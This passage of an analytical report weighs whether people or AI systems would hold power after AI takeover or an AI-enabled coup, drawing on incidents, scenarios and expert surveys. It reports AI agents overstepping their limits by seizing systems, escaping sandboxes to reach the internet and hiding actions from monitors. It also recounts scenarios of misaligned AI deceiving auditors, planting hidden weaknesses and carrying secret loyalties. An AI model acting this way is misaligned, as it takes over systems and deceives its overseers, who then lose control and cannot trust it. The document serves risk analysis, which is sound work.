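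By that definition, OpenAI lost control for a while, since it failed to constrain the agents and could not reliably stop actions it had not noticed. It did not lose power in the fuller sense. OpenAI was in charge throughout according to the replacement test, because it could shut down the models and carry on without them, and did so once it understood what was happening. It did worst on the knowledge test, because it learned the most important fact about its agents from their victim.

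In these incidents, the agents were probably just doing their tasks too zealously. Their aims limited the damage in July because they abandoned systems that did not help with the test. But if agents with a larger task found control of a whole organisation useful, overzealousness alone might lead them to take it. The incidents do not show that such agents would then try to keep it.

### The training pauses

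OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the best evidence that developers can still halt their most capable systems. In August it paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources into safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It also stopped using them internally, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Both training and internal use resumed on 1 October after 11 days, and OpenAI announced this on 23 October.

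During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses that let them leave their restricted environments, reach the internet and communicate with one another. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors, though this does not mean that no route exists.

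On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its product safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI has since agreed to give Apollo Research, METR and two other groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia notes that Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

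The pauses show that OpenAI could stop its models once it had decided to. They are weaker evidence about whether a developer would decide in time. In early July, OpenAI had suspended some of its tests, repaired the fault it knew about and restarted the tests within days, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

They also came at a point when stopping caused fairly little disruption. OpenAI lost 11 days of training and of internal work with its best models, but its researchers could continue with older tools. At a company where AI led 26% of the research, such a halt might delay about a quarter of the work, and at 90% it would delay nearly all of it. Rivals that kept going would gain more each time, which is one reason to want a verifiable international mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, as Anthropic has called for. A government that relied on AI to run its air defences or distribute its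 food could not switch the AI off for 11 days unless it had kept people who could do the work.

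## Scenarios, expert surveys and probability estimates

No government yet depends on AI so heavily that it could not switch the AI off, so nobody has observed who would hold power in that situation. Forecasters have instead used detailed scenarios, surveys and personal estimates. Most of this work concerns how a catastrophe might happen or how likely it is, and much less concerns whether people or AI systems would be in control afterwards.

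### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its research and builds increasingly capable systems. One of them, Agent-4, works on its successor, Agent-5. When signs appear that Agent-4 is misaligned, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, while a Chinese project is close behind.

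In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's aims. AI then spreads through the economy and the armed forces until no human controls it. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recounts that in the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain confirms that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. OpenBrain's later systems are aligned, and the superintelligence it finally builds obeys the committee. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing Kokotajlo's newer work, sum up the two endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

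Power is highly concentrated in both endings, and the decision about Agent-4 determines who holds it. The committee can still make that decision because OpenBrain can go back to older systems and keep operating. By the replacement test, the committee holds power over Agent-4 on the day of the vote. A year later, with AI running factories and weapons, the same vote might have had no effect.

In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4. A reader could object that a system that capable would talk the committee out of it. Perhaps Agent-4 is brilliant at AI research but only moderately good at office politics, or perhaps the committee decides before Agent-4 hears about the meeting. If neither is plausible, the slowdown ending is less likely than it looks, and the race ending is close to what such a reader already expects.

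The race ending deserves more weight as a forecast than the slowdown ending. According to *AI 2027*, the writers reached the race ending by starting in the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for any particular ending. A note in *AI 2027* explains that the slowdown ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. The slowdown ending is therefore better evidence that people could keep control than that they would.

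The story also gives little evidence about how long human rule would last, because it assumes that the final superintelligence is aligned with the committee. Shutting down Agent-4 only gives researchers another attempt at alignment. If the committee had an even chance of voting to slow down, and the later research had an even chance of succeeding, people would keep control in a quarter of cases.

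### A company head who wins quietly

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, by the AI Futures Project, retells the story with the head of OpenBrain as the villain. In July 2027 he worries that the government will push him aside. He has private access to a version of Agent-3 that never refuses requests and keeps no record of conversations, and he asks it whether he could make the company's AI secretly loyal to him.

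The main obstacle is the automated monitors that report suspicious activity to people. Chinese spies were recently found at the company, so he pretends to be running a confidential investigation into insiders. A few obedient employees give him the access he lacks. With some monitors off and some logs altered, copies of Agent-3 train the company's systems on corrupted data. When Agent-4 arrives, it appears to follow OpenBrain's published rules but really serves him.

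The government then sets up its oversight committee, but too late. The company head loses his special access and has to vote like the other members, but Agent-4 discourages them from seeking more power and passes its loyalty on to Agent-5. In early 2028 the government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals. The heads of those companies insist on having their own AI audit Agent-5, but Agent-5 is capable enough to deceive the auditors. The Pentagon is reluctant to put Agent-5 in charge of weapons, so it asks Agent-5 to design simpler AI for them, and Agent-5 leaves hidden weaknesses in the code.

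He never needs to use those weaknesses. Agent-5 writes his speeches, promotes favourable stories about him on social media and undermines his rivals. An ally wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him an adviser. He eventually holds the real power, somewhat like a shogun, while the president's role is ceremonial. Chinese diplomats negotiate with him before the two presidents meet to shake hands.

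The committee in this story looks much like the one in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, except that its members only think they rule. Like Reeves, the company head could be mistaken about being in control. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a takeover in which the AI was only exploiting him would look basically identical from outside.

The story's four main assumptions are that developers solve alignment in time, that reliably checking an AI's goals remains harder than instilling them, that one company in one country has a commanding lead (three to six months in the story), and that the company's head wants power badly enough to act. The AI Futures Project admits that the first two are in tension, because it is hard to see how developers could give an AI the intended goals without being able to tell what its goals are. It adds that safety researchers tend to doubt that alignment will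 be solved in time.

If solving alignment required a government-organised slowdown, the plot would be harder to carry out, because officials would probably be watching the company's internal work. The AI Futures Project also thinks a sufficiently concerned government could stop insiders from building in secret loyalties much more easily than it could prevent misalignment. Both points suggest that more government attention might reduce the risk of this kind of human takeover faster than the risk from misaligned systems.

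### Close rivals and slower development

Both stories give one company a long lead. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, by the AI Futures Project, instead gives OpenBrain two rivals, each only a month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. A committee that paused for two months would lose first place, so it would have a much stronger reason not to shut down a suspect system. But a company head with a secretly loyal AI would face two other systems almost as capable as his own. Close competition could therefore make it harder for people to keep control and harder for anyone, human or AI, to hold all the power.

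Kokotajlo's team has since described the future it would prefer in *AI 2040: Plan A*, where the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway AI self-improvement and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe the years before then as a cautious decade in which people solve alignment, share the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the argument that slower development would reduce both the danger of losing control and the concentration of AI power in a few companies and countries. Under the plan, several companies in several countries would build up towards superintelligence together. The extra time helps with both problems because people can test each generation of systems before they depend on it. A slowdown run by a small secret committee would allow the same testing but would not spread the power.

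War games are another way to explore such choices, and they informed *AI 2027*. Players typically act as governments, companies and sometimes AI systems, and a referee decides what their moves achieve. This can reveal options a single writer would miss, such as a general refusing to connect his weapons to a company's network. But if the organisers tell the person playing the AI that it is misaligned, the game cannot show how likely misalignment is. The winner also depends on how much the referee thinks a capable AI can do. A series of games would be more informative if organisers varied the AI's aims, hid them from the other players, and recorded at the end which side could still replace the other.

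### Davidson's two estimates of 10%

On the AXRP podcast, Davidson said he would pick 10% as the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States if he had to, but called the number "very made up". He gave roughly the same probability for AI takeover and did not set a deadline for either.

He reached the first figure by judging how likely each step was. He expects very few companies to develop superintelligence, and their heads to use it to gain at least a little more influence. He is less sure that any of them would do something as extreme as building in a secret loyalty, or that the plot would work. He suggested that two such steps might each have a 40% chance, which gives 16% for both. If the earlier, likelier conditions had a 60% chance of holding, the total would be just under 10%. He also wondered whether the figure should be higher, because either a company head or a president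 could lead a coup.

The risk varies a good deal by country. Davidson considers it very large in China and Russia, since their leaders have already taken at least half the steps towards total control. An estimate of the chance that a ruler anywhere in the world uses AI to make his power absolute would therefore be higher than 10%.

Davidson's figures imply that people and AI are equally likely to end up in control only if coups and AI takeovers never happen in the same future. If half of the American coups later turned into AI takeovers, and his 10% for AI takeover included these, AI would end up in control in 10% of cases and the coup leader in only 5%. If every coup turned into an AI takeover, no coup leader would keep power. Davidson's two figures are compatible with any of these cases, and he was not asked on the podcast how much they overlapped.

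### The condition on the estimate for company heads

Members of the AI Futures Project guess that the chance of a company head using AI to become dictator is between 2% and 20%, depending on the member, conditional on avoiding AI takeover. Their guesses would be higher if they included small groups as well as individuals.

The 2% to 20% range assumes that AI takeover does not happen, so the overall chance is that range multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. If AI takeover has a 40% chance, the overall chance is 60% of 2% to 20%, or 1.2% to 12%. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

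| Assumed chance of AI takeover | Overall chance of a company head as dictator, lowest guess | Highest guess |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 20% | 1.6% | 16% |
| 40% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 70% | 0.6% | 6% |

Under the highest guess, a company head's dictatorship is more likely than AI takeover only if the chance of AI takeover is below about 17%. Under the lowest guess, the threshold is about 2%. With the 40% figure, AI takeover is more than three times as likely as the dictatorship even under the highest guess.

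The calculation leaves out futures in which company heads rule for a few years before their AI displaces them, because those include an AI takeover. It also treats the 2% to 20% as fixed, though it may depend on why AI takeover became less likely. If the reason were close government supervision of companies, company heads would also have less chance to plot, but they might have more if alignment turned out to be easy.

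The range cannot be compared directly with Davidson's 10%, which covers coups by presidents as well as company heads, but only in one country. The two estimates are also not independent, because Davidson and Hadshar both gave the AI Futures Project feedback on its scenario, which draws heavily on Forethought's report. Few people have studied the question closely, so it makes sense for them to consult one another, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between researchers who had worked separately. An error in a shared assumption, such as that one company will gain a commanding lead, would affect several estimates at once.

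Other rankings reflect importance as well as likelihood. 80,000 Hours ranks power-seeking AI takeover as the world's most pressing problem and AI-enabled power concentration among the most pressing. Davidson told AXRP that he would also put AI takeover first in importance, with coups perhaps second, but that extra work on coups would do more good because so few people are doing it. Someone could agree with either ranking and still think a coup is more likely than an AI takeover.

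### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a much larger group. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts took part across three rounds, and 214 completed all three. The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert judged only the ones they claimed to know about. Eighty people judged power centralisation and 125 judged misalignment. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030.

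| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm if current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

The gap between 18% and 17% means very little, because the uncertainty range around the first figure alone runs from 12% to 25%. The expected effect of precautions is slightly more informative. The experts thought precautions would cut the risk from misalignment by nearly half and the risk from power centralisation by about two-fifths. One expert called power centralisation perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, and only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often.

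These figures are probabilities of catastrophic harm, not of a dictatorship or an AI takeover. Saeri and colleagues gave more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of catastrophic harm. Their category of power centralisation included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could have been thinking of a financial disaster. An authoritarian takeover that did not spread worldwide or become permanent would normally count as "severe", one level below catastrophic, so the 18% might not include a successful coup in one country.

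The two risks cannot be added together, because experts could reasonably have counted some outcomes under either heading. One example is a president who seizes power with a misaligned AI army and then loses control of it. The survey had no question about who would be in control at the end.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts specialise in AI risk and have no record of accurate forecasting. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be more worried than their colleagues. In research on long-range forecasting, specialists have often given extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than *superforecasters* have, who are chosen for their accuracy on past questions. Forecasters in an earlier tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, though AI could take power without killing everyone. All the answers in the Delphi survey predate the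 attack on Hugging Face.

The experts disagreed about misalignment at a basic level. Some thought that AI has no goals of its own and that any harm would come from human values built into it. Others replied that AI systems had already shown that they could deceive and that developers had not widely adopted suitable controls. The first group would presumably expect any concentrated power to stay with people, however much of the work AI did.

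A 2021 survey came closer to comparing the different routes. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to judge which of several scenarios was responsible. The choices included takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse and war, and the researchers disagreed considerably. Their answers predate ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest, but few later surveys have had respondents divide probability between human and AI causes in this way.

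Small changes in the wording of a survey question can also change forecasts by decades. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance of AI being able to automate all human tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance of AI automating all human occupations by 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close, yet they are 69 years apart. Anyone using such surveys to date the late stage could therefore reach very different answers depending on which question they used.

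### A simulation of concentrated power

A simulation posted online in March 2026 supports the claim that concentration of power is a more likely danger than misalignment. The argument is that misalignment leads to disaster only under particular conditions, whereas concentration needs only a growing advantage for whoever controls AI and a political system too slow to respond, so it could happen even if alignment succeeded. The simulation's creator estimates a 55% to 65% chance that within 20 years, ten or fewer organisations will control over 60% of the world's effective economic power in a way that democratic means cannot reverse.

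In the model, AI companies gain power as they replace workers. The public takes about a year and a half to recognise the problem, and governments take another two and a half years to act. Meanwhile the companies spend more on lobbying, which weakens the laws that pass. The chance to intervene ends in about 2027, and the companies reach the 60% threshold between 2031 and 2041, depending on how fast AI replaces workers.

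One important assumption is that a small lead keeps growing. The simulation's creator supports this with measurements showing that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months. But if two companies both improve at that rate and one is three months ahead, the leader's systems can always handle tasks about 1.35 times as long as its rival's. If the doubling time fell to four months for both, the ratio would rise to about 1.7 and stay there. A lead keeps growing only if the leader improves faster than its rivals. That could happen if the leader has better AI to do its research, but the doubling time alone does not show that it will.

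The result also depends heavily on how much lobbying weakens the law. The model multiplies a law's strength by the fraction that lobbying leaves intact. If a law would be 40% effective without lobbying and lobbying removes 80% of the effect, it ends up 8% effective. If lobbying removes only half, the law is 20% effective. The model bases the growth of lobbying's influence on lobbying budgets, but a company that spends seven times as much does not necessarily get seven times as much of what it wants. The model's creator considers this the part with the weakest evidence.

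The headline probability of 55% to 65% for the predicted autocracy does not quite fit the reasons given for doubting it, which include competition between American and Chinese blocs (15%), successful reform (15%), a sudden public awakening (10%) and physical limits on AI (10%). If those outcomes are mutually exclusive, they total 50%, leaving at most 50% for the autocracy. This error is small given how rough the estimates are, but it shows that the headline figure did not come from the simulation.

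A more serious problem is that the model contains no misaligned systems. It calculates only concentration, so it cannot show that concentration is more likely than misalignment. It also does not distinguish between people holding power and AI holding it. If ten companies controlled 60% of the economy, the model would produce the same numbers whether their directors were firmly in charge or approved whatever the companies' AI proposed.

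### Why forecasters disagree

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, examined what divides people who discuss AI risk in public. They used several language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and sort each premise into one of five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Human coders checked the results for 30 speakers. On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The models judged the conclusions contradictory in 82% of 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments by different speakers.

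The disagreements about existential risk came mostly from differing forecasts and beliefs about causes. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage. He also thinks people will have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AI, as spam filters block unwanted email. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks such control would require extremely complex software to run for a century or more without an error, even while the system changed itself.

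If LeCun is right, neither people nor AI systems are likely to end up with concentrated power. Yampolskiy's view implies that a ruler who relied on superintelligence would probably lose control eventually, though perhaps not in his lifetime. Researchers could help settle at least part of this disagreement by measuring how quickly rivals match a new system and whether a defending AI resists manipulation by a stronger one.

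The study covers only people who appeared on one podcast, and it does not separately address who would hold concentrated power. Definitions may matter more for that question than for extinction, which everyone can recognise, because forecasters may disagree about whether a figurehead counts as a human ruler. They could avoid this problem by estimating something more specific, such as the chance that a ruler could still replace his AI systems ten years after taking power.
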